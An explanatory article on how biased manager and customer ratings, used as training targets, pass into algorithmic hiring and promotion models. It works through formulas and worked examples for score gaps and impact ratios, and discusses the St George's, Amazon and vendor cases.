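# Manager and customer ratings as training targets: how past bias enters algorithmic hiring and promotion

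## What a selection model is trained to predict

A selection model is a computer program that scores job applicants, or employees in line for promotion, by predicting how well each would do in the job. It bases these predictions on patterns in records of past workers. Employers often buy such models from software vendors and use them for screening, which narrows a large pool of applicants to a list of people to interview. Applicants may answer a questionnaire, play a short computer game or record a video, and the model scores what they did. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019 and found eight that built their assessments from data on the client's own past and current employees.

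Someone has to choose a recorded outcome for a selection model to predict, because a program cannot look for "good workers" in general. This outcome is the *target*, and the value recorded for a past worker is that worker's *label*. For example, a salesperson's label is a sales figure if the firm chooses monthly sales as the target, or a grade if it chooses the annual review. Neither the sales figure nor the grade is the same as *true performance*, which is how well the person does the job. A rating is supposed to measure true performance but may do so badly.

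### How a selection model is made

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the starting point for building a selection model as a spreadsheet with one row for each person the firm has hired. One or more columns record how each worker did. The other columns hold what the firm knew when the person applied, such as schooling, earlier jobs and test answers. The model's builder decides which workers to include and which facts about them are worth collecting.

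Next, the builder picks the target, the column of data the model will predict. A hiring manager can say only that she wants good workers, but the builder has to choose a specific measure. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department where some officers make many arrests and others are good at building rapport with the community. If the department picks arrests as the target, the model will give high ranks to applicants who seem likely to make many arrests, and over time the force will fill up with them.

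The builder next chooses the inputs, the facts about an applicant that the model may use. The builder may exclude some because the firm measured them badly or because the law forbids them. Even if race is excluded, an address or the name of a high school can still be a fair guide to a person's race, because American housing and high schools are so segregated. An input that carries information about group membership without naming the group is a *proxy*. Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst described one case in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. They reported that a software firm called Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Evolv knew that distance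 could track race and dropped it, but other companies kept using it.

Once the table, target and inputs are fixed, the computer trains the model by searching for the rule that best reproduces the past workers' labels from their inputs. For example, the rule will probably give some weight to a college degree if officers with degrees did much better than those without, and it will give none to handedness if left-handed and right-handed officers did equally well.

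A common way to train a selection model is to look for the function f that minimizes the average of (y − f(x))² over all past workers, where x is a worker's inputs and y is the label. Given enough data, f(x) is close to the average label of past workers whose inputs were x. True performance does not enter the calculation, so if y is a manager's rating, f(x) predicts the rating a manager would give.

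Finally, the builder runs a *held-out test*, checking the model's predictions on labelled cases that were not used in training. This guards against a model that fits the quirks of one dataset and fails on the next. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of Netflix's contest for the best prediction model, in which the company kept one dataset secret. If the teams had seen that dataset, they could have tried model after model until one happened to fit it.

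A held-out test does not protect against bad labels. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains that the test cases usually got their labels from the same process as the training cases, so the result shows how well the model predicts the label but not when the label is wrong. A model that predicts biased ratings very accurately will score well. *Validation*, the evidence that a selection procedure predicts or measures job performance, therefore requires more than a good test result, because that result is evidence about performance only to the extent that the label reflects performance.

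Once the model has passed, the employer feeds in the new applicants, gets a predicted label for each and ranks them.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people confuse when they argue about "the algorithm". The *screener* takes in one applicant's details and returns a prediction. The *trainer* produces the screener from past data. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible. The screener follows mechanically from what people gave the trainer, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it cannot by itself add bias beyond what came in with the target, the inputs and the training procedure, in which they include the choice of past workers. An investigator who finds that a screener marks women down can therefore ask what target the trainer was given and who chose it, without deciphering the screener's weights. Often someone at the employer will have chosen it, because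 the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied generally let clients decide what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long people stay.

A selection model can't learn from the performance of applicants the firm rejected, because outcomes exist only for people it hired. This is the *selective labels* problem. The firm often chose those people for reasons the data don't record. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. If interviews predict job performance at all, a model trained on his hires will underrate women applicants, even though every label is accurate. Prejudice can also skew the records in women's favor. If a manager hires women only when they are exceptional, the women in his records will look better than the women who apply.

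### Human judgments and direct measures

Some targets are counts of things that happened, such as units produced, cars sold or months in the job. Others are somebody's opinion.

A model trained on past hiring decisions learns from recruiters' opinions. Every applicant has a label, hired or rejected, so the selective labels problem does not arise in the same form. But the label does not measure performance, and the model predicts what the recruiter would have done. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model that learns from those decisions may learn to reject these graduates too.

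A *supervisor rating* is a manager's recorded assessment of a worker's performance or potential. It is at least meant to measure performance, though it reflects only one manager's view. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has rated its disabled workers lower than other workers who performed equally well. A model trained on those ratings cannot detect the bias and treats them as accurate.

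A *customer rating* is a score that a customer gives a worker, like the stars a passenger gives a driver. Customers usually see one transaction, know little about the job and aren't accountable for the score. An employer can question a manager about a harsh review but can seldom question a passenger.

The concern with both manager and customer ratings is *label bias*, a systematic gap between label and true performance that differs between groups. Managers who rate everyone 0.3 points too low on a five-point scale still leave workers in the right order. But if they underrate only older workers by 0.3 points, an older worker who deserves a 4 gets a 3.7 and ranks below a younger colleague who deserves a 3.8. How much of that 0.3-point gap appears in the model's predictions depends on its inputs.

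Direct measures avoid the rater's opinion, but somebody still has to choose among them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a data-entry firm, where output seems especially easy to count. The firm could count the data each employee enters, or it could count hours at work, on the argument that an idle computer wastes money. Hours may differ between men and women because of their duties at home. An accurate count can also reflect the effects of bad treatment. If a workplace is hostile to women, the women in it may produce less, and a model trained on their output will predict low output for the next woman who applies. This is not label bias, because the output was recorded correctly, and a better rating form would not fix it.

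Industrial psychologists named these faults long before hiring models existed. They call the outcome against which they check a selection test the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts its list of faults from a 1950 article by Brogden and Taylor. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the job, as a sales figure does when a salesperson also trains newcomers. It is contaminated if it reflects something other than job performance. In SIOP's example, a supervisor knows that a worker came top in a reasoning test and rates her decisions more highly because of it, so the test appears to predict performance better than it does. The same thing could happen if managers saw a selection model's scores before writing their reviews. SIOP also lists the supervisor's liking for the worker,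 and whether the two share an ethnicity, as factors that make ratings less accurate.

### Why employers use ratings

The simplest reason for training on ratings is that they already exist. Cappelli and Conyon (2016), in *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, cite a small American survey from 1996 in which all but 2.8 percent of respondents said their organization appraised its workers, and a 2010 survey that put the figure at 91 percent of employers worldwide. These numbers are old, and most union workplaces are an exception, but few other measures of performance are nearly as common. Many companies keep no comprehensive and accessible data on employee performance, as Raghavan and colleagues note, so model builders have to use whatever data is available.

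Ratings are also easy for a model builder to obtain. Personio, a maker of human-resources software, lets a firm add a standard scale question to its manager reviews ("How would you rate the employee's performance?") and then shows the results for everyone in the review cycle together. These results are nearly ready to use as training labels, and the firm has already collected them for other purposes, such as deciding on pay and promotion.

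The better argument for ratings is that they can cover the whole job. Much of what an employee does has no obvious unit of output, such as the quality of dealings with customers and colleagues, which Cappelli and Conyon mention. Even where a good count exists, employers often don't rely on it alone. A financial trader's returns are about as objective as performance data can be, yet trading firms also use subjective appraisals, because a trader can help or hurt the firm in ways the returns don't show. Car dealers do something similar with their sales staff.

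Because ratings are so broad, nobody can say exactly what goes into one. Supervisors typically combine hard facts like absenteeism with their own impressions in a single score, with no consistent weights. They also decide during the year what each person should work on, and Cappelli and Conyon compare them to a referee who makes up the rules during the game and then enforces them. Two people who did identical work can get different ratings because their manager had asked different things of them. Cappelli and Conyon think such differences may be informative, which seems right for running a department. But if the training data contain only the final score, the people training a model can't distinguish a manager's legitimate reasons from her prejudices.

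Psychologists who study selection tests also rely on supervisors, as vendors do. *E Pluribus Unum*, an article on the criteria used to judge these tests, criticizes recent reviews in the field for treating supervisor ratings as the only measure of performance. It suggests that ratings may seem independent because they come from an outside party, and it argues for also measuring performance with job knowledge tests and work samples, in which a person does part of the job.

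### Where the concern was set out

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014 draft, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), Barocas and Selbst start from the premise that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that the data may let it inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. They go through the steps of building a model and show how discrimination can enter at each one. In the 2014 draft, they note that an employer that wants a more rounded target than sales or tenure may use the grades in annual reviews, and then inherits any inconsistency in those reviews. They also warn that if prejudice shaped past decisions and the trainer treats those decisions as correct examples, the model will infer rules with the same prejudice.

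Five years later, Kleinberg and colleagues made the point about human judgments in general. They write that asking the trainer to predict a human judgment instead of an external measure of the outcome is perhaps the most important way a builder can unintentionally introduce disparate impact. They name manager assessments and customer ratings as common cases, and say that using such data could well produce disparate impact and "on certain assumptions" could also amount to disparate treatment. They do not state those assumptions in that passage.

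In US law, *disparate impact* is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. If an employer's test screens out far more women than men, the employer has to show a business need for the test, and can still lose if an alternative would have met that need as well with a smaller gap.

*Disparate treatment* is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. It includes both an open rule that no women may apply and a neutral-looking requirement that an employer adopted to keep a group out.

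Barocas and Selbst are less hopeful than Kleinberg and colleagues about what the law can do here. They expect the source of the discrimination to be unusually hard to find and to explain to a court, and they fear that many models would be lawful under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, simply because they predict something. Kleinberg and colleagues think an algorithm should make discrimination easier to prove than it is with a human recruiter, who may not know her own reasons. But this depends on the firm keeping the training data and a record of its choices, which they want regulation to require.

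## How bias in a rating passes into the model

When managers underrate one group of workers, a model trained on their ratings gives lower scores to similar applicants, even those no manager has rated. The model uses applicants' records as inputs, so the more an applicant's record resembles those of the underrated workers, the more points the applicant loses.

### The formula

Suppose managers rate women b points below men who do the job equally well. Let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A past worker's label is then

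rating = true performance − b·G + noise

The noise is whatever else moves a rating, such as the manager's mood that day. Assume that it averages zero for women and men alike, whatever their inputs. The employer leaves sex out of the inputs, X. With enough data the model predicts the average rating of past workers who had the same inputs, so an applicant's score is

score = E[true performance | X] − b·P(G = 1 | X)

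Here E[true performance | X] is the average true performance of people with inputs X, and P(G = 1 | X) is the proportion of those people who are women. If nine in ten past workers with a certain record were women, the model lowers the predicted rating of every applicant with that record, man or woman, by 0.9b.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a slightly more general version in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. The penalty in their version can vary at random from worker to worker, as long as it depends on sex and nothing else in the application.

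The average gap between the groups follows from the formula. Write π for P(G = 1 | X) and p for the overall proportion of women. The average of π is E[π²]/p among women and (p − E[π²])/(1 − p) among men. Subtracting gives (E[π²] − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which is the variance of π divided by the variance of G. In other words, it is the share of the variance in G that the inputs explain. So if the legitimate part of the score, E[true performance | X], has the same average in both groups,

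score gap = b × (share of variance in G that the inputs explain)

The share is 0 when the inputs carry no information about sex and 1 when they reveal it completely.

The condition about the legitimate part can fail even when the labels are fair. Isley and colleagues trained a model on admissions scores to which they had added no bias against either sex, yet the model scored applications somewhat lower when the researchers rewrote them to look male. They attribute this to inputs that left out some things that mattered for admission and were more common among women, so the model used signs of sex as a substitute. A gap in a model's scores therefore doesn't prove that the ratings were biased.

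### A worked example

This example assumes equal numbers of women and men with equal ability, and sets b at 0.4 standard deviations of the ratings, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. (The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average.) If the inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in G, the average value of P(G = 1 | X) is 0.625 among women and 0.375 among men. Women therefore lose 0.25 standard deviations on average and men lose 0.15, a gap of 0.10.

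The remaining gap of 0.10 is only a quarter of the original penalty, but its effect on how applicants rank depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores. A model's scores always spread less than the ratings it was trained on, because two workers with the same application can earn very different ratings but must get the same score. For a well-fitted model, the standard deviation of the scores, measured in rating standard deviations, equals the correlation between scores and ratings. If that correlation is about 0.3, the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a gap of 0.10 is about a third of a standard deviation of the scores.

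If the scores follow a bell curve in each group and 20 percent of the men pass the cut-off, then the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the men's average and 1.17 above the women's, so about 12 percent of the women pass. The women's *impact ratio*, their selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 12/20, or 0.60.

If the scores had spread as widely as the ratings, 17 percent of the women would have passed with the same gap of 0.10, for a ratio of 0.87. If the employer could have chosen applicants by the biased ratings themselves, with the full 0.4 penalty, about 11 percent of the women would have passed. The model therefore hardly reduces the penalty's effect on who passes, even though it cuts the penalty in rating points by three quarters.

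The gap in standard deviations of the score is b times the share of G that the inputs explain, divided by the correlation between scores and ratings. A model that predicts ratings poorly from inputs that predict sex well can therefore put women at a larger relative disadvantage than the managers did. This happens roughly when the share explained is larger than the correlation. The table keeps b at 0.4 and the spread within each group at 0.3, and changes only how well the inputs predict sex.

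| Share of variance in G explained | Score gap | Gap in standard deviations of the score | Women who pass when 20% of men do | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 16% | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 7% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.5% | 0.07 |

A stricter cut-off also lowers the ratio. With the 25 percent figure, the ratio is 0.74 when half the men pass and 0.48 when only 5 percent do. Employers who use a model to cut thousands of applications to a short list pass few applicants, so their ratios are at the low end of this range.

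Isley and colleagues tested the bottom row on real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then added points to the men's scores and subtracted the same number, on average, from the women's. They trained models on the altered scores, using a numerical summary of each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts. The summary had no explicit field for sex, but sex could still be inferred almost perfectly from the documents. As the researchers increased the artificial advantage, the bias in the model's scores grew about as the formula predicts. When men gained 2.5 points on average and women lost 2.5, the top 20 percent of scores contained practically no women. The average true score of the selected class also fell, because weaker men had displaced stronger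 women. Since the bias was artificial, the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much bias real ratings contain.

### Why deleting sex or race does not remove the bias

The worked example assumes that the employer deleted sex from the inputs. If the employer had kept it, the inputs would explain all of G, and the model would apply the full 0.4. Deleting sex moves the employer up the table by an amount that depends on the other fields in the file.

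Deleting the column that records sex usually leaves a lot of information about sex in the rest of the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples: a first name on a résumé, which reveals sex by itself, and a browsing history, whose entries reveal it only in combination. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested the deletion on the Adult data, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing the gender column left both the accuracy of the models and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged.

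Removing gendered words from applications hides more than deleting the column for sex, but much information about sex remains. Isley and colleagues used a language model to neutralize names, pronouns, titles and words such as "waitress" in the applications, then trained a program to guess the applicant's sex from the remaining text. Given a random man and a random woman, the program correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time. If the signal of sex follows a bell curve in each group and the groups are the same size, this means the inputs explain about 30 percent of the variance in G. The 25 percent in the worked example is therefore a reasonable guess for long written applications after a serious attempt to hide sex. A short questionnaire may reveal much less.

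It is easiest to see where the penalty goes in an example with one input. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, imagines a society in which everyone's monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, and employers then take 500 away from immigrants. In her made-up data of ten people, the immigrants have 4 years of education on average and the natives 6.6. A data scientist who wants to be fair leaves out ethnicity, fits a straight line to education alone, and gets

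salary = 602 + 128 × education

Of the 128 the model adds for each year of education, 100 is the true reward and 28 comes from the immigrant penalty. In a linear model, the 28 equals the penalty coefficient (−500) times the covariance of education and ethnicity, divided by the variance of education. The model predicts a salary gap of 333 between natives and immigrants. The true reward for education accounts for 260 of that, and the penalty accounts for the remaining 73. The formula for the score gap gives the same result, since education explains 14.6 percent of the variance in ethnicity in these data, and 14.6 percent of 500 is 73.

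The model also changes who is penalized. It recommends a salary of 730 for a native with one year of education who actually earns 1,100, and 1,882 for an immigrant with ten years who actually earns 1,500. The penalty has moved from immigrants to people with little schooling, native or immigrant, and immigrants suffer more only because more of them have little schooling.

Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on the comparison. A model that used ethnicity openly would reproduce the whole 500 on top of the 260, so leaving ethnicity out more than halves the total gap. Compared with a salary that depended on education alone, leaving it out adds 73 to the gap. It also makes the penalty harder to find, because the model no longer has a coefficient for immigrant status.

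Giving the model all the available data, instead of deleting a field, can also fail to recover the true signal. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulated people's criminal behavior and their arrests, with police arresting more people for the same behavior in some neighborhoods. Adding the neighborhood to a model always improved its predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of behavior worse where the neighborhood had little to do with behavior. They prove that adding an input worsens predictions of the true outcome whenever, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the richer model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with that outcome.

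Suppose a hiring file records membership in a women's sports league, and this membership is a pure proxy for gender, unrelated to how well someone works once the other inputs are known. Adding it to the model improves the prediction of ratings, because managers rate women lower, but worsens the prediction of performance. A builder who keeps any input that raises accuracy will keep this one, since accuracy also rises on the held-out test, where the ratings carry the same bias.

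In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues split the gap in average scores between two groups into four parts: the real difference in performance, and the amounts added by the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. In the worked example these are 0, 0.40, −0.30 and 0. The amount for inputs is negative because they contain so little information about sex that most of the penalty stays out of the scores. An employer that buys richer data about its applicants may be moving that −0.30 closer to zero, which would let more of the penalty into the scores.

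Adding more past workers won't help either, because the model converges to b·P(G = 1 | X) as the data grow. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) showed this on the Adult data in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*. They built a hypothetical "true" label by raising the share of women marked as high earners to match the men's, then trained models on the original labels. They added up to 200 labelled people, one at a time, using a method designed to pick those who would most reduce the gap in performance between men and women. As the data grew, the gap in accuracy narrowed when measured against the original labels but widened when measured against the hypothetical true ones. The method had also wrongly identified men as the disadvantaged group, because the model was more accurate for women when judged by the original labels.

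### Penalties that are not uniform

The formula assumes that managers subtract the same b, on average, from every woman's rating, and that their ratings are otherwise equally accurate for both sexes. Real ratings may depart from these assumptions in several ways, some of which matter more than the average penalty.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews, and cites research finding that reviews of some groups are both skewed downward and a less reliable guide to how good the workers are. The skew is the bias b. The effect of the lower reliability depends on its cause. One possible cause is that managers know less about some of their staff.

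If managers' ratings of women just vary more widely around the truth, the errors average out and do not bias the model's formula for or against women. They still make the model less reliable for women, especially if the firm has employed few of them.

The effect is different if managers' ratings respond less to women's performance than to men's. Suppose a man who performs one standard deviation above average gets a rating one standard deviation above average, but a woman who performs equally well gets a rating only half a standard deviation above, because her manager gives middling ratings to people he hardly knows. Women who perform badly are also rated closer to average, so men and women have equal average ratings and b is zero. If the inputs reveal sex completely, women's scores will spread half as widely as men's, 0.15 against 0.3. A cut-off that 20 percent of men pass will let through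 under 5 percent of women, an impact ratio of about 0.23, even though average scores are equal. If the cut-off were lenient enough for 80 percent of men to pass, 95 percent of women would. Weaker proxies for sex would give a smaller effect in the same direction. An employer that checks only whether men and women get the same average rating would miss this effect.

The penalty may also depend on the work: a manager may rate women fairly as analysts and harshly as team leaders. The b in the formula then becomes the average penalty for women with inputs X, and the loss falls mostly on applicants whose records show the kind of work that raters judge harshly in women. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 in one job and zero in another, so that the average is still 0.4. If the inputs explain 25 percent of G among the applicants for each job, and the employer sets each cut-off so that 20 percent of men pass,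 20 percent of women will pass for the fair job and 7 percent for the other. The pooled impact ratio is about 0.66, although the ratio is 1 for the fair job and about a third for the other.

A penalty tied to the work can also distort the weight a model gives to a relevant input. Isley and colleagues note that if women do more public service and raters are biased against women, the model may put too little weight on public service, which hurts women whose service makes them well qualified. In another simulation, they gave a bonus to applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. They trained one model only on criteria that admissions officers considered relevant. Its scores did not change when the researchers altered the signs of sex in an application, but the quality of the class it selected still declined as the bonus grew, because the favored majors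 were among the relevant criteria. Removing proxies can't repair this, since the employer has good reason to use the distorted input.

Firms also use ratings to decide whom to keep. Suppose a firm dismisses everyone whose first review falls below a line, and 10 percent of the men fall below it. With b at 0.4 and ratings that follow a bell curve, 19 percent of the women do. The women who remain are on average better workers than the men who remain, because they had to clear the same line despite biased ratings. Their ratings are still lower, but the gap has shrunk from 0.40 to about 0.26 because the lowest-rated women are no longer in the data. Comparing the ratings of current staff therefore underestimates the bias.

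The same dismissals also bias targets that look objective. If the firm trains its model to predict who is still employed after a year, 90 percent of men and 81 percent of women in the records will have survived the first review, and the model will learn this difference from whatever inputs reveal sex, even though the data contain no ratings. Promotion has the same weakness. Li and colleagues use it as an example of a label with two flaws, because promotion is not the same as skill or potential and because managers decide who gets promoted.

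### When biased hiring helps the excluded group

A firm has ratings only for the people it hired, who are seldom typical of all applicants. The calculations so far have treated them as typical, and the direction of the resulting error is sometimes surprising.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) studies a manager who discriminates in hiring. He sees the application, X, and things nobody records, such as how the interview went. He hires a white applicant when he expects performance of at least c, and a Black applicant only when he expects at least c + τ, where τ measures his prejudice. Someone later trains a model on the measured performance of the people he hired, with race among the inputs.

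If the manager hired a white and a Black worker with identical applications, the Black worker had to clear a higher bar, so something unrecorded, such as a strong interview, must usually have made up the difference. Among workers with the same application, the Black workers he hired will therefore tend to perform better than the Black workers a fair manager would have hired. The model has no record of the interviews, so it attributes the extra performance to race. Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ increases, the model's predictions rise for Black applicants and stay the same for white applicants, which they call *bias reversal*.

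The predictions are too high for the average Black applicant, who has not passed such a hard interview. This error happens to favor the people the manager kept out.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, where prejudice means searching Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. They deleted some searches from the records to imitate more and less prejudiced officers. When they trained a model to predict whether a search had found contraband, more prejudice in the records led the model to place fewer Black people in the riskier half of its ranking. When they trained it on the same records to predict whether the officer had searched the person, more prejudice led it to place more Black people in that half.

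The second result is the ordinary inheritance of bias. Rambachan and Roth prove that it holds in general when the label is the human decision. It also holds when someone fills in missing outcomes with zeros, which in hiring would mean recording rejected applicants as people who would have failed.

Bias reversal therefore requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, that the decision maker apply a different threshold to one group, and that the decision maker act on useful information missing from the data. If the model cannot use race, the result still holds when the other inputs reveal race perfectly. When they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can widen or narrow.

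Rambachan and Roth openly assume that performance is measured fairly, and they say their model rules out label bias. In that model, prejudice affects only which people are in the data, but a prejudiced manager who hires people and then reviews them also affects the ratings used as labels.

Stricter hiring of women can offset part of the bias in their reviews. In the example of women and men, with b at 0.4, suppose the unrecorded part of what the manager sees at the interview is worth 0.3 standard deviations of the rating. Among applicants with the same application, he hires the better half of the men but only the top 16 percent of the women. The men he hires will perform 0.24 standard deviations better than the typical man with the same application, and the women 0.46 better than the typical woman. Strict hiring therefore raises the women's performance by 0.22 relative to the men's. The managers'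 reviews lower the women's ratings by 0.4, which leaves a net penalty of 0.18. If the inputs still explain 25 percent of G, the score gap is about 0.045 and the impact ratio about 0.80, compared with 0.60 when hiring was fair.

In this example, biased hiring offsets some of the bias in the ratings. An employer can't rely on this, because the size of the offset need not match the size of b. A firm that hires fairly but rates unfairly gets no offset. If a manager hires only the women who interviewed badly, prejudiced hiring adds to the penalty from the reviews.

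The offset is also likely to fade once the firm starts using the model. Women will no longer have to do better than men at the interview to be hired, so the next group of women in the records will have been chosen less strictly. Their managers will still rate them 0.4 too low. When the firm retrains the model on those workers, the net penalty will rise from 0.18 toward 0.4, and the impact ratio will fall toward 0.60.

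## What happened when models learned from human judgments

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, had written it to reproduce the grades that admissions staff gave to written applications, so its target was purely human judgment. A regulator later investigated, which makes this one of the few cases where outsiders learned how a selection program worked.

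### St George's and Amazon

Franglen, himself an assessor, wanted to save the staff time and make their choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how he analyzed the way the staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until its scores matched theirs. Model training now automates this kind of adjustment, which he made by hand. In 1979 the program and the staff graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which about three-quarters of applicants failed.

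The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant with a non-European name could lose 15 points, and women lost three on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the British regulator. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

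Lowry and Macpherson write that the program only reflected existing bias. This is probably right, since Franglen took his rules from the staff's past choices, but the agreement figure can't prove it. Disagreement on 5 percent of 2,000 applicants is 100 people a year, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. To settle the point, someone would have to compare how often the staff and the program rejected the same women and the same applicants with non-European names. Neither account gives the range of the scores, so it is also unclear how much 15 points mattered. The target was a grade on an application, so the records can't show how the rejected applicants would have done as doctors.

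The staff at St George's were not unusually prejudiced by the standards of the time. Twelve percent of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. The Independent later reported a study of 28 British medical schools, which found that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to get a place at 12 of them. St George's stood out because its penalties were written down as numbers that an investigator could read. Many of its own staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

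Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the better-known case, but much less is known about how it worked. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models recognized about 50,000 terms from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, and the tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

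By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool treated men and women differently for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found but could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

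Amazon never published what its résumé-screening model was trained to predict. The usual explanation for the model's bias, that most of the résumés came from men, is not enough by itself. Suppose 80 percent of past applicants were men, and Amazon hired 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of equally qualified women. Training a model to predict who got hired would then give it no basis for lowering the score of a résumé containing the word "women's". The model could learn to do so if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than similar men, or if it was trained to predict later reviews in which managers had underrated women.

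A third possibility is that the tool scored applicants by how closely their résumés resembled those of existing staff. Any term that few engineers used would then count against an applicant, even if nobody at Amazon had judged a woman unfairly. Goodman interprets the case in roughly this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. All three explanations fit the published facts, so the case is weak evidence about biased ratings, although it is good evidence that the wording of résumés can reveal an applicant's sex.

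### What vendors' clients choose to predict

Most employers don't build their own models, so vendors' practices matter more than Amazon's. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors and found that 15 offered customizable assessments. When a vendor trained a model on a client's own data, the client could choose performance reviews as the target, but Raghavan and colleagues don't report how many clients did. One vendor, Good & Co., invited employers to "replicate your top performers", which leaves open who identifies the top performers.

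Other vendors avoided the client's ratings. Some had experts read the job description and choose which traits mattered, such as "grit" or teamwork. The vendors then scored applicants on those traits. This removes the manager's opinion from the label, but the vendor still has to check its measure of grit against something, usually another psychological test.

Of the eight vendors that used client data, five published nothing about validation. Only seven of the 18 vendors discussed compliance or unequal selection rates in any detail, and every concrete promise concerned the model's scores. HireVue and pymetrics, for example, described testing a model for unequal selection rates, then removing or giving less weight to inputs closely tied to sex or race. That can shrink the gap that biased ratings cause, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the ratings, so an employer that reads such a promise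 still doesn't know whether they were fair.

Raghavan and colleagues warn that practices may have changed since their 2019 review.

### Models against the recruiters

In the cases so far, models reproduced unfair treatment or appeared to, but these cases don't show whether applicants would have done better with the human selectors. At St George's, without the program, applicants would have been assessed by the same staff whose decisions it had copied.

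*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared models with recruiters at a Fortune 500 company. The study used 88,666 applications that the company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone. Interviewers met the rest and voted on whom to hire, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

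The researchers trained a standard model on the applicants the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used it to select from those who applied later. The model predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. This outcome also depends on human judgment, but that of the interviewers rather than the recruiters who read the résumés. It depends, too, on whether the applicant accepts the offer, though a version that predicted offers alone gave similar results.

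They also built a model that explores. It starts from the same prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Predictions are less certain for applicants whose records differ from those already in the data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the exploring model ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher, because that interview will add more information. Both models were retrained as new outcomes came in.

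| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models selected more people whom the company would hire, and more women, than the recruiters did. But the standard model cut the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it.

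The models' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues estimated those applicants' outcomes from the outcomes of similar applicants who did get an interview. This method would overstate the models' performance if recruiters had been rejecting weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. To check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did no better. The recruiters therefore don't seem to have acted on useful information that the models lacked, which is one of the conditions for the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe.

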